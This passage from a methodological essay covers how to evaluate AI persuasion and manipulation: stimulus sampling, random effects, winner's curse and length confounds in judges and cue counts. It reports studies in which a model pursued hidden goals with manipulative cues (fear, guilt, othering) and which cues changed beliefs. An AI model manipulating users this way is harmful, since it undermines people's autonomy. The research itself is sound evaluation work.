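Recruiting more people makes false positives more common. With one text per condition and 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the correct standard error falls only from 3.0 to 2.8 points. The evaluator would report a standard error of 0.3 points, and the false-positive rate would rise to about 85%.

Adding texts is often much cheaper. Twenty texts with about 260 people per condition give the same precision as three texts with 1,000 people.

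The formula holds if the evaluator draws the texts independently, divides people evenly among them and uses different texts in the two conditions. It also assumes that the variation among texts is the same in both conditions, and likewise the variation among people. If the texts cover several issues, both conditions need to cover the same ones, or the evaluator could mistake a difference between issues for a difference between conditions. A shared control group does not increase this standard error, because its average cancels when the evaluator subtracts one persuasive effect from the other.

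Repeating the experiment with the same texts doesn't reduce the error caused by their peculiarities, because the same peculiarities recur. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use a new, and often larger, set of stimuli.

### Fixed and random effects

Treating texts as fixed effects supports conclusions only about the texts in the experiment. A health agency that has written two leaflets and will print one is right to use fixed effects and leave $s$ out of the formula. A random-effects analysis includes $s^2/k$ in the uncertainty because the texts are treated as examples from a larger set. Conclusions about factual appeals in general, or about what a model writes, require random effects.

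The evaluator has to estimate $s$. The averages for individual texts would differ even if all the texts were equally persuasive, because different people read them. With 20 texts and 50 readers each, chance differences between readers add a variance of 400/50 = 8 to the text averages, twice the 4 that comes from real differences between texts. A random-effects model estimates the variance due to readers from the scatter among people who read the same text, then subtracts it.

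Estimates of $s$ are unreliable with very few texts. With three texts per condition, the evaluator must estimate $s$ from six texts, and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate widens the 95% margin of error from 3.6 to 5.2 points. With one text per condition, the evaluator cannot estimate $s$ from the data.

*Fixed or random?* reports simulations, based on measurements of plants on several mountains, in which the number of groups strongly affected the rate of false positives. Adding groups beyond five made little further difference. Five texts per condition therefore seems a sensible minimum for controlling false positives, but more texts still improve precision. In the worked example, the standard error falls from 1.5 points with five texts to 1.1 with 20.

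Some researchers analyse the results once by person and once by text, and trust a difference that is significant in both analyses. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, points out that these separate analyses don't keep the false-positive rate at its nominal level. The evaluator needs a single statistical model that includes variation between people and between texts.

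Wells and Windschitl defend random effects against the common objection that a few hand-picked texts aren't a random sample of anything. They reply that treating stimuli as random doesn't require random sampling, and that experimenters rarely sample participants at random either. This defence is fair, but it leaves open which larger set of texts the result applies to. Five emotional messages written by one researcher in an afternoon will probably resemble each other more than emotional messages in general do. The estimate of $s$ would then be too low and the margin of error too narrow.

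Part of this objection disappears with language models. If an evaluator generates 20 messages from one prompt and keeps them all, they are random draws from what that model writes in response to that prompt at those settings. The objection still applies to the prompt, which somebody chose by hand, and to the messages if somebody discards the weak ones.

Using many texts also does not remove a confound shared by all the texts within a condition. If all 20 factual messages are longer than all 20 emotional ones, the experiment gives a precise estimate of the combined effect of content and length. Simonsohn (2025) makes a related criticism of the whole tradition in *Stimulus Plots*, a post on the blog Data Colada. He and his co-authors argue that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out confounds, and worry less about whether those stimuli resemble the rest of the category.

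*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* describes the selection of stimuli in psychology as typically unsystematic and undocumented. It proposes a reproducible procedure for sampling stimuli within defined groups, and plots that show the result for each stimulus separately. If an evaluator tests 20 texts, these plots show whether most of them persuade or two of them produce the whole effect, which an average would hide. Ranking models also requires generalising beyond the tested texts, so the plots are best used alongside random effects.

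### Seven hundred and twenty messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) applied these principles in a spring 2024 survey experiment to test whether larger models write more persuasive political messages. They used the same 10,000 examples to train 22 open models to follow instructions. These models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading commercial models at the time.

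Each of the 24 models argued for ten American policy stances, such as abolishing the electoral college. For each stance, it wrote one message in response to each of three prompts, which made 720 messages in total. The prompts were paraphrases of one another, and all asked for about 200 words. One began "Write an argument", another "Craft a persuasive message" and the third "Generate a persuasive message".

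*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure in more detail. The study randomly assigned each of 25,982 American adults to an issue and then to an AI message, a human message or no message. People in the AI group read one message by a randomly assigned model and rated the stance on four 0–100 items. On average, about 27 people read each AI message, which is far too few to judge a single message, but each model wrote 30 messages.

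The team first estimated each message's effect against the control group for its issue, then combined these estimates in a statistical model with random effects for messages, language models and issues. The standard deviation of the effects was 3.42 points across messages, compared with 2.32 across issues and 0.98 across language models of the same size.

The 3.42 points are probably an overestimate for a single current model answering a single prompt, because they include incoherent messages by the smallest models, differences between the three prompts, and cases where a model did unusually badly on one issue. Given this figure, the 2 points in the worked example still seem realistic or a little low.

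A model of average size moved people by 5.77 points. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 2.9 more points, though a curve with smaller gains among the largest models fitted slightly better. If two models really differ by 2.9 points and the evaluator tests one message from each, a spread of 3.42 points between messages gives the less persuasive model a 27% chance of coming out ahead, even with unlimited participants. With 30 messages from each model, the chance is well under 1%.

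Larger models seemed more persuasive mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent, on-topic text that argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion, although they warn that this doesn't prove the explanation. Message length didn't significantly predict persuasion either, but every prompt asked for about 200 words and participants read messages of 150 to 250 words, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of length.

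The human benchmark is weaker than the rest of the design. It consisted of ten messages, one per issue, which the team chose because people had found them persuasive in an earlier study. No model was significantly more persuasive than these messages, but that result doesn't show how the models compare with human writing in general.

The three prompts are also paraphrases of one another. Using three is better than using one, but they are too similar to show how the models would compare if the instructions asked for a story or for statistics.

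### When every participant gets new text

A thousand conversations contain a thousand different texts, but often only one prompt. Let $p$ be the standard deviation of the effects of prompts that could equally well represent the condition, and $q$ the number of prompts per condition. The formula becomes:

$$SE^2 = 2\left(\frac{p^2}{q} + \frac{s^2 + e^2}{n}\right)$$

The variation between texts is now in the second term, where a large number of participants makes it negligible. With $s = 2$, $e = 20$ and $n = 1{,}000$, variation between texts raises the standard error by less than a hundredth of a point. The variation between prompts is still in the first term. If $p$ is 1 point, the standard error is 1.7 points with one prompt per condition and 1.1 with five. An evaluator who ignores the variation between prompts would report 0.9 in both cases.

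When two models receive the same prompts, any effect that a prompt has equally on both cancels out of the comparison, so $p$ needs to cover only the interaction between model and prompt. That interaction was large for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Text generated afresh for each conversation may also vary less than it appears to. A model might cite the same statistic in most conversations about a sugar tax. If it does so under any instruction, the statistic is part of how that model persuades, and the evaluator should count its effect. If the model cites it only because of how one prompt is worded, the effect is specific to that prompt, and running more conversations with the same prompt won't average it out.

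Many participants also share the same issue. In the scaling study, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect ran from 4.07 to 7.48 points, which is wide for an experiment with almost 26,000 people. Most of that width comes from the small number of issues. Ten issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 points contribute a standard error of 0.73, out of roughly 0.87 in total. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 issues. If those issues varied as much, they would contribute less than a tenth of a point to the standard error.

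### Picking the best variant

If all the variants in a test are equally persuasive, the best-scoring one leads only by luck. If they differ in persuasiveness, part of its lead is real, and the evaluator can estimate how much.

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 texts on 1,000 people, 50 per text. The texts have an average true effect of 6 points and a standard deviation of 2. Each text's estimate has a standard error $\sigma$ of 20/√50, or about 2.8 points. (This leaves out the control group, which affects all the texts equally.) If $m_k$ is the average of the highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 draws, then on average:

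$$\text{winner's measured effect} = 6 + m_k\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2} = 6 + 1.87 \times 3.46 \approx 12.5$$

$$\text{winner's true effect} = 6 + m_k\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}} = 6 + 1.87 \times \frac{4}{3.46} \approx 8.2$$

The winning text's true effect is about 2.2 points above average, but its score overstates that effect by 4.3 points. With ten times as many readers, the overstatement would shrink to 0.7 points, and the evaluator would choose a better text, with a true effect of about 9.4 points.

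Testing the winner on a fresh sample and reporting only the new result corrects the estimate, which then averages 8.2 points. Using half of the original 1,000 people to choose the winner and the other half to test it also corrects the estimate. But only 25 people then read each text in the first round, which makes the choice a little worse, so the winner's true effect averages 7.7 points.

Without a fresh sample, the evaluator can shrink the estimate of the winner's lead over the average text. Real differences between texts account for 4/(4 + 8), or a third, of the variance in scores, so about a third of the measured 6.5-point lead is probably real. A random-effects model makes this adjustment automatically, but the adjustment depends on a good estimate of $s$, so a fresh sample is safer.

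Tappin and Hewitt used simulations to find out whether choosing the best message in this way is worth the money. For a vaccination campaign with a budget of $105,000, they estimate that the best plan is to test seven messages on 4,500 people, which would increase the campaign's impact by about 8%. The gain is modest partly because they assume a correlation of only 0.5 between a message's effect in a survey and its effect in a real campaign, and a new sample of survey participants would not correct for that.

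The new test also has to match the claim. Showing the winning message to new readers measures how persuasive that message is. To claim that the winning prompt is the best, the evaluator has to test new messages that the model writes from that prompt, because the first one may have been unusually good.

Retesting the chosen texts on new participants does not correct for having picked one model's text from a larger pool. If two models are equally persuasive on average, the best of 20 texts from one will be about 2 points more persuasive, on average, than the best of three from the other. New participants would confirm the gap because those two texts really do differ.

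## How length and wording affect measures of manipulation

Evaluators measure a model's propensity to manipulate by counting the manipulative cues in its replies, such as appeals to guilt or invented deadlines. A longer reply has more room for cues, so a wordy model can look more manipulative than a terse one even if both are equally likely to manipulate in any given sentence.

### Counting cues in replies of different lengths

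Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of containing a cue, independently of the others. The chance that a reply of $n$ sentences contains at least one cue is:

$$P(\text{at least one cue}) = 1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

This gives 9.6% for a 5-sentence reply and 26.1% for a 15-sentence reply. An evaluator who counts replies that contain a cue would report that the wordier model manipulates almost three times as often. The table compares several ways of counting for conversations with five model replies.

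| Measure | 5-sentence replies | 15-sentence replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with a cue | 2% | 2% |
| Share of replies with at least one cue | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| Share of conversations with at least one cue | 39.7% | 78.0% |
| Average number of sentences with a cue per conversation | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The rate per sentence describes how manipulative the model's writing is, so it suits a developer who wants to know whether retraining changed the model's style. It is a poor measure of what happens to users, because padding lowers it. A user who receives a one-sentence threat has been threatened whether the reply is 5 sentences long or 20, but the rate is 20% in the first case and 5% in the second.

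The share of replies with a cue measures the risk to someone who asks one question and reads one answer. The share of conversations with a cue measures how many users meet any manipulation. If every attempt to manipulate is a harm in itself, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, the average number of cues per conversation comes closest to the total harm. By that measure, the wordier model in the example does three times as much harm. Length is a confound only if someone concludes that the model's style is more manipulative.

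Cues in real replies are unlikely to be independent of one another. A model might manipulate throughout some replies and not at all in others, and reply length would then not affect the share of replies that contain a cue. An evaluator therefore needs to check how that share changes with length in the actual replies before correcting for length.

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used a correction of this kind. It compared arguments by three older language models with arguments from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Software scored each sentence for nine social signals, such as expressing trust or sharing knowledge, and each message received the score of its highest-scoring sentence. These signals aren't manipulative in themselves, but the scoring has the same problem as counting cues, because a longer message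 has more chances of containing a high-scoring sentence.

To compensate, Dönmez and Falenska gave less weight to signals in long messages. If $z$ is how far a message's length lies above or below the average, in standard deviations, a signal in that message counts as:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+z} \ \text{ if } z \ge 0, \qquad w = 2 - \frac{1}{1-z} \ \text{ if } z < 0$$

A signal counts as 1 in a message of average length, 0.5 in a message one standard deviation longer and 1.5 in a message one standard deviation shorter. For the invented replies, with an average length of 10 sentences and a standard deviation of 5, this weighting raises the 9.6% to 14.4% and lowers the 26.1% to 13.1%. The two models then look about equally manipulative, as they should.

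Whether the weighting works depends on the standard deviation of the lengths, though. If it were 2.5 sentences, the weighted figures would be 16.0% for the short replies and 8.7% for the long ones, and the terse model would look almost twice as manipulative. If it were 10 sentences, the figures would be 12.8% and 17.4%. The weights depend on how much lengths vary in the sample, not on how quickly the chance of a cue rises with length. Reporting the rate per sentence next to the unweighted share is simpler and easier to interpret.

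### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy in nine studies with 10,101 people. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The policy questions included whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, participants divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements.

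Participants in each domain were split about evenly among three conditions. Under explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Participants in both conditions exchanged at least five messages with the model. The control group read six cards that favoured one side.

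The researchers recorded four yes-or-no outcomes. A belief "flipped" if someone moved from the opposing side of the scale's midpoint to the promoted side. It was "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. The other two outcomes were whether participants made a commitment in principle (signing a petition or asking to consult an adviser) and whether they committed money (giving up or staking part of their bonus).

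The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts. Each cell lists the percentages for explicit steering, non-explicit steering and cards, in that order.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped | 49 / 46 / 31 | 65 / 62 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 46 |
| Belief strengthened | 56 / 55 / 47 | 49 / 42 / 17 | 59 / 50 / 58 |
| Commitment in principle | 40 / 39 / 34 | 20 / 19 / 17 | 21 / 21 / 20 |
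| Commitment of money | 15 / 15 / 12 | 62 / 60 / 52 | 11 / 10 / 10 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who flipped for each person who didn't. For flipped beliefs about policy, explicit steering had an odds ratio of 2.10 relative to the cards (95% interval 1.64 to 2.69). The odds rose from about 0.46 to 0.97, but the share of people who flipped rose by a factor of about 1.6, so people were not twice as likely to flip.

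In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed beliefs significantly more often than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller. The model got more people to sign petitions and to stake their bonus on an investment, but its effects on donations and on requests for financial advice were not statistically clear. In health, only explicit steering outperformed the cards, and only at flipping beliefs, while non-explicit steering was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may not hold in another.

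### Did more manipulation persuade more people?

In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging another group). Yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues (propensity) doesn't consistently predict how well it manipulates people (efficacy), so evaluators need to measure both.

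The recommendation is sound, but the evidence for the finding is weaker than the size of the project suggests. Explicit steering flipped a share of policy beliefs 3 or 4 percentage points higher than non-explicit steering did. With roughly 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference is about −3 to +10 points, so the extra cues may have helped appreciably.

The cue counts also cover only public policy. Explicit steering persuaded significantly more people than non-explicit steering on one of the two belief measures in finance and on both in health, but the team did not count cues in those conversations. Propensity might have predicted efficacy in those two domains.

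The two instructions also differ in more than the number of cues they produce. A reply that devotes three sentences to guilt has less room for evidence, much as the information prompt may have displaced GPT-5's calls to action. The outcomes could be similar even if the cues made the model more persuasive, because the lost evidence could offset their effect.

The team also looked at individual cues. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer beliefs, and conversations with othering or attempts to make people doubt their sources of information tended to change more. The researchers didn't correct these exploratory results for the number of correlations they tested. Conversation length is also a problem, because a conversation with more replies is more likely to contain any given cue.

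Suppose appeals to guilt have no effect on beliefs, and each reply has a 10% chance of containing one. Half of the participants are open-minded, receive five replies and change their belief 60% of the time. The other half are resistant, keep arguing for ten replies and change their belief 20% of the time. An appeal to guilt then appears in 41% of open-minded participants' conversations and 65% of resistant participants' conversations. Beliefs change in 35% of the conversations that contain an appeal to guilt and 45% of the others, so appealing to guilt seems to backfire. The positive results for othering are harder to explain this way, unless the model tends to disparage other groups once someone has begun to agree.

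*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight methods of evaluating persuasion and offers tentative evidence that persuasion and manipulation are separate things to measure. Average agreement was 0.45 between methods that use the same type of task (rational persuasion or manipulation) and 0.06 between methods that use different types. With only eight methods, this gap was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.39). The gap was smaller when methods were grouped by whether they use short or long exchanges (0.31 within groups and 0.20 between them), and it wasn't significant either.

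### How the cues were detected

Akbulut and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply contained any of eight cues. They divided the number of replies with at least one cue by the total number of replies in the condition. A reply with one appeal to fear therefore counts the same as a reply with five. Longer conversations also affect the result more, since one with ten replies counts twice as much as one with five.

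The paper doesn't report how long the replies were in either condition, so nobody can convert its figures into rates per sentence. It is still possible to ask how large a difference in length would be needed to explain the gap. If the chance of a cue per sentence were the same in both conditions, and sentences were independent, the ratio of the lengths would have to be:

$$\frac{\ln(1 - 0.303)}{\ln(1 - 0.088)} \approx 3.9$$

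Length alone could explain the gap only if replies under explicit steering were almost four times as long, which seems unlikely for the same model in the same kind of chat. If they were twice as long, length would raise the share from 8.8% to 16.8%, leaving much of the gap unexplained. The instruction to manipulate almost certainly made the model's style more manipulative, but the size of the change is uncertain.

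Length could much more easily explain a smaller gap between two models. If one model used cues in 8.8% of its replies and another in 12.9%, the second model's replies would only need to be one and a half times as long to account for the whole difference.

The share of replies with cues also cannot exceed 100%, which compresses differences between highly manipulative conditions. The team ran simulated conversations in which another language model played the participant. Cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, a ratio of 2.9, compared with 3.4 for real participants. But under the same assumptions as before, the implied ratio of cues per sentence at equal length is slightly higher in the simulations (4.1) than with real participants (3.9), so the apparent fall in the ratio may come entirely from the 100% limit.

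The researchers compared the judge with experts on clear examples, where it was right 94.8% of the time. They also compared it with ordinary raters on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, where its accuracy was only 57.3%. On a small sample of these hard cases, experts agreed with the judge more than with the ordinary raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation, but its agreement with the experts was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

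The judge's mistakes can also depend on length. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sentences. A model that never manipulates would then appear to do so in 2.5% of its 5-sentence replies and 7.2% of its 15-sentence replies. In the simulated conversations, the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies even when the researchers had told the model simply to help the participant decide. Some of those may be false alarms, so it would be useful to validate the judge on harmless replies of several lengths too.

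### What the comparison with cards leaves mixed together

The comparison with cards, like the *Levers* comparison between conversations and single messages, does not separate the effect of interaction from the effects of the amount of text and the time people spend on the subject. The odds ratios reflect all of these effects, along with any effect of the model's persuasive skill.

The model's replies could contain far more text than the cards. The six British cards in favour of live facial recognition contain about 140 words in total. The minimum of five replies would contain 500 words at 100 words each, or almost 1,500 at the 294 words per message that the AI wrote in the debater study. Akbulut and colleagues report neither the amount of text nor the time participants spent reading.

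The cards also vary in length and presentation. The six Indian cards in favour of replacing farm subsidies with cash contain about 300 words, roughly twice as many as the British cards on facial recognition. The team presented the policy cards as summaries of search results, the finance cards as the views of analysts, and the health cards as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. A difference in odds ratios between domains may therefore reflect how convincing the cards were.

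Under explicit steering, beliefs became stronger in 49% of the finance conversations and 59% of the health conversations. The odds ratio for strengthened beliefs still makes the model look far more persuasive in finance, at 4.76 compared with 1.04 in health, because the cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs in finance, compared with 58% in health. However, the model did flip beliefs at the highest rate in finance.

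The health results also show that conversation isn't always more persuasive than reading. Under non-explicit steering, the model strengthened 50% of beliefs, 8 percentage points fewer than the cards, although participants probably read more text in the conversations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics made the model follow its instructions closely and become dull. Participants rated its repetitiveness 4.25 out of 5 in health, but they also rated it 3.90 in finance, where the model was very persuasive, so repetition is at most part of the explanation. Ratings of the model's knowledge differ more (2.78 in health and 4.06 in finance).

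A better control for studying manipulation would be a conversation about the same subject with a model told to help people decide, whose replies are of similar length. The researchers already used such a model in their simulations. With human participants, it would equalise interaction, text and time, leaving the hidden goal as the main difference. The cards are still a reasonable control for testing whether a chatbot with an agenda changes more minds than a biased web page.

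### Judges that favour long or short text

Length can also influence the grades that language models give to whole answers, even when cues aren't counted. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises research in which GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of comparable quality, and sometimes preferred a long answer that was wrong. Reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots, also learned to favour longer answers.

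The two main corrections are the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval in 2024, and AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

More recent evidence shows that judges no longer all have the same length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges with two kinds of comparison, which together distinguish a preference for length from an ability to recognise completeness. In one, the longer answer was a padded version of the shorter one, so a judge that assesses quality should have no preference or slightly favour the shorter one. In the other, the shorter answer was incomplete, so the longer one was better.

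Three judges, labelled Pro, Llama and Flash, favoured the padded answers (+0.40, +0.44 and +0.24, where zero means no preference). The fourth, Claude, slightly disfavoured them (−0.12). All four usually identified the complete answer, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, so the judges that favoured padding still responded to quality to some extent.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, but the direction varied. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A correction designed for GPT-4 in 2024 could worsen the scores of one of these models.

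An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias of the particular judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that grade answers about images, does this by comparing the judge's accuracy in two groups of cases:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the longer answer is better} - \text{accuracy when the shorter answer is better}$$

If a judge is right 85% of the time when the longer answer is better and 65% of the time when the shorter one is, its measured length bias is 20 percentage points. This gap may exaggerate the bias if the cases where the shorter answer is better are harder to judge for other reasons.

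This check matters even more for judges of persuasiveness, because longer messages often do persuade people better. Suppose the longer message is the more persuasive one in two-thirds of test cases. A judge that always picks the longer message would be right 67% of the time, which looks like some understanding of persuasion, but its length bias would be 100 points. It would be useless for comparing messages of equal length, and anyone could raise a message's score by padding it.

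Length could bias a judge of manipulation in either direction. A judge that favors thorough answers might overlook one appeal to guilt in a long and otherwise helpful reply. A judge that looks for any suspicious sentence will find more of them in longer text. The clearest test is to insert the same manipulative cue into short and long versions of a reply and see whether the judge detects it equally often.

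### Longer instructions for the judge

The judge's instructions can also be confounded with length. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of replies from Change My View. Only one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind, so guessing would be right half the time.

In their method, the judge analyses each reply six times, each time looking for a different strategy, such as attacking someone's reputation, distraction or manipulative wording. After each analysis, the judge scores the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 10, and the reply with the higher average score wins. Describing the strategies makes the instructions longer than a plain request to assess persuasiveness, so any improvement might come from the extra length.

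To test this, the team wrote a long generic instruction that didn't mention the strategies and had GPT-5 rephrase it five times, keeping every version longer than the average strategy instruction. The judge used all six versions, and the team averaged its scores. This controls for instruction length and the number of scores. The table shows the percentage of the 807 test pairs that each judge got right.

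| Judge | Short generic instruction | Long generic instructions | Strategy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.1 | 58.4 | 61.8 |

Labruna and colleagues conclude that the strategies explain the improvement more than the length of the instructions does. The table broadly supports this, because extra length had no consistent benefit. Switching from the short generic instruction to the long ones helped Llama, hurt Gemma and made less difference to the two Gemini models.

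But the result differs between judges. For Llama, the strategy instructions gained 7.2 points over the short instruction and the long generic ones gained 4.0, so length or averaging could explain more than half of the improvement. For Gemini 1.5, the strategy instructions beat the long generic ones by 0.12 points, or one pair out of 807. If two methods disagreed on 30% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, and only Gemma's 5.2-point gap would clearly exceed what chance is likely to produce.

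The comparison also somewhat favours the strategies. The team tried several wordings of the strategy instructions and kept the most accurate one for each judge, but describes no such search for the generic instructions. A second version of the method, which trains a small neural network on the strategy scores, was more accurate still. But that network learned from thousands of labelled pairs, so its lead over an untrained baseline is weak evidence that the strategy instructions are better. The highest accuracy in the study, 64.5%, came from this version with OpenAI's o3, which the researchers left out of the length test to save money.

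The control also doesn't account for the length of the replies being judged. The researchers who built the dataset paired replies on similar topics, but Labruna and colleagues don't report how often the longer reply won. A baseline that always chose the longer reply would show how much of the accuracy above 50% a judge could achieve from length alone.

The format of the question had a much larger effect than the length of the instructions. When the team showed a judge both replies together and asked which was more persuasive, the judge usually chose the second. Llama was right 81.7% of the time when the winning reply came second and 30.7% when it came first. Scoring each reply separately removes this bias. Randomising the order stops position from favouring either side on average, but it doesn't make individual judgements more accurate. Llama's accuracy in random order was only 55.8%.

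## Recording, matching and adjusting for length

Evaluators can record differences in reply length, reduce them, or assign lengths at random. Recording length lets them see whether it could be confounding a comparison. Length instructions, caps and matched averages make the conditions more alike but rarely equal. Evaluators have to randomise length to find out how much it contributes to persuasion by itself.

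### Keeping a record

A basic log records the word count of each message, the number of turns, the delay before each reply, the time the participant spent on the page and whether the software cut a reply short. Keeping this log takes almost no effort, and researchers can't recover the delays later from a transcript saved without timestamps.

Words are a safer unit than tokens when the conditions use different models, because developers split text into tokens differently. A provider's token count may also include hidden reasoning that participants never see. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which ranks chatbots by having them debate one another, avoids the differences in splitting by measuring every model's text with the same software. It assumes 4/3 tokens per word, so its 300-word limit is about 400 tokens.

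Evaluators should also state whether an average length is taken over replies or over conversations. Suppose one conversation has two replies of 100 words each and another has eight replies of 40 words each. The average over all ten replies is 52 words, but averaging within each conversation first gives 70. A similar difference in method may explain why Hackenburg and colleagues report 54 words per message for the debaters before coaching, but used an average of 51 to set the restricted AI's target.

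Two models can have the same average response length and still give participants very different amounts to read. Suppose one always writes 150 words, while the other writes 50 words to half of the participants and 250 to the rest. If the persuasive effect is 9.5 points at 150 words and changes by 2.5 points with every doubling or halving, the first model's average effect is 9.5 points and the second's is only 8.4. An evaluator who reported only mean lengths would miss the reason for this difference, so the length log is most useful when the report gives the spread in each condition or a plot of all the lengths.

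Recording length is worthwhile even when researchers control the format tightly. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had a chatbot argue against an expert-recommended budget for a fictional flood barrier. For half of the 407 participants, it explained its points with analogies from their work or hobbies. Every answer followed a template with an opening sentence, three bullet points and a closing sentence, but the personalised answers averaged 119 words and the others 98. About half of the extra words came from a sentence mentioning the participant's background, and the rest from longer bullet points.

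Time can differ even more than word count. In one study in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), some participants watched a video of a person arguing for a policy, while others chatted with a persuasive model. The video about the minimum wage lasted 30 seconds, and the chat could last up to 500 seconds. Without a record of how long people chatted, nobody could tell whether the chat was twice as long as the video or sixteen times as long.

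Reading time also helps show how much of the text people read. At 200 words a minute, a 294-word message takes almost 90 seconds, so a participant who answers after 15 seconds has probably skimmed it. The measure is noisy, because someone who takes three minutes may have spent part of that time doing something else.

### Asking for a length

The easiest way to make lengths more similar is to specify a word count in the prompt. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic asked people and five of its Claude models for arguments of about 250 words. The arguments supported 56 claims on subjects such as AI companions and the ethics of space exploration. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Each model wrote arguments using four different prompts. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before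 and after reading an argument.

Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, were not significantly less persuasive than the human ones. Requesting the same length from everyone was sensible, since the models might otherwise have written far more than the people. But Anthropic's post gives only the requested length, not the actual lengths. If the human writers averaged 200 words and Opus 280, the near tie would suggest that people would have been more persuasive at equal length. If the older models tended to stop short of the requested length, part of the improvement between generations might come from following length instructions better.

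Anthropic published the arguments, so anyone can count the words. Separate counts for each prompt would be best, because the most persuasive prompt allowed models to invent facts and sources, which may have made the arguments longer.

There are good reasons to check. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested how well 26 models followed length instructions in English and Chinese, with targets from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters in Chinese). For each answer, they calculated the deviation from the target:

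$$\text{length deviation} = \frac{\text{actual length} - \text{requested length}}{\text{requested length}}$$

When asked for an exact length, GPT-4o missed by 31% on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 30%, and o3-mini, the best model, by 13%, counting responses that were too long or too short. These averages include very long targets, which were the hardest, so errors are probably smaller at the lengths that persuasion studies use. Newer models may also do better, but the problem has not disappeared. *LARFT* (2026) describes a method of training models to follow length instructions, and loose compliance was also a problem in the debater study.

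Length errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average unless the evaluator ignores their direction. If a model is asked for 150 words and writes 100, then 200, its average deviation is zero, although each reply misses by a third. Zhang and colleagues created a separate score partly to prevent this.

Models were much better at obeying an upper limit than at matching an exact length. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 97 when the instruction asked for at most a given length and 49 when it asked for exactly that length. But a prompt with an upper limit can still leave one model writing twice as much as another, because a 70-word reply and a 150-word reply both obey a limit of 150 words.

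Models can't be relied on to report their own word counts. Zhang and colleagues found that models misjudged how much they had written, and one small model tended to report the length it had been asked for even when its answer was longer or shorter. Most models also wrote too much when the instructions were in Chinese, so evaluators running the same experiment in several languages need to check the lengths in each.

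In the study of model size, Hackenburg and colleagues addressed length during training. They compared three sets of examples for teaching the models to follow instructions and chose one partly because it produced messages closest to 200 words. Only researchers who train the models themselves can do this.

### Caps and truncation

A cap sets a maximum length, and the least strict kind is an instruction to the model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the prompt tells AI debaters not to exceed a word limit and adds that a short paragraph has about 100 words. It also tells them to omit a concluding summary because more rounds will follow, which leaves more words for arguments.

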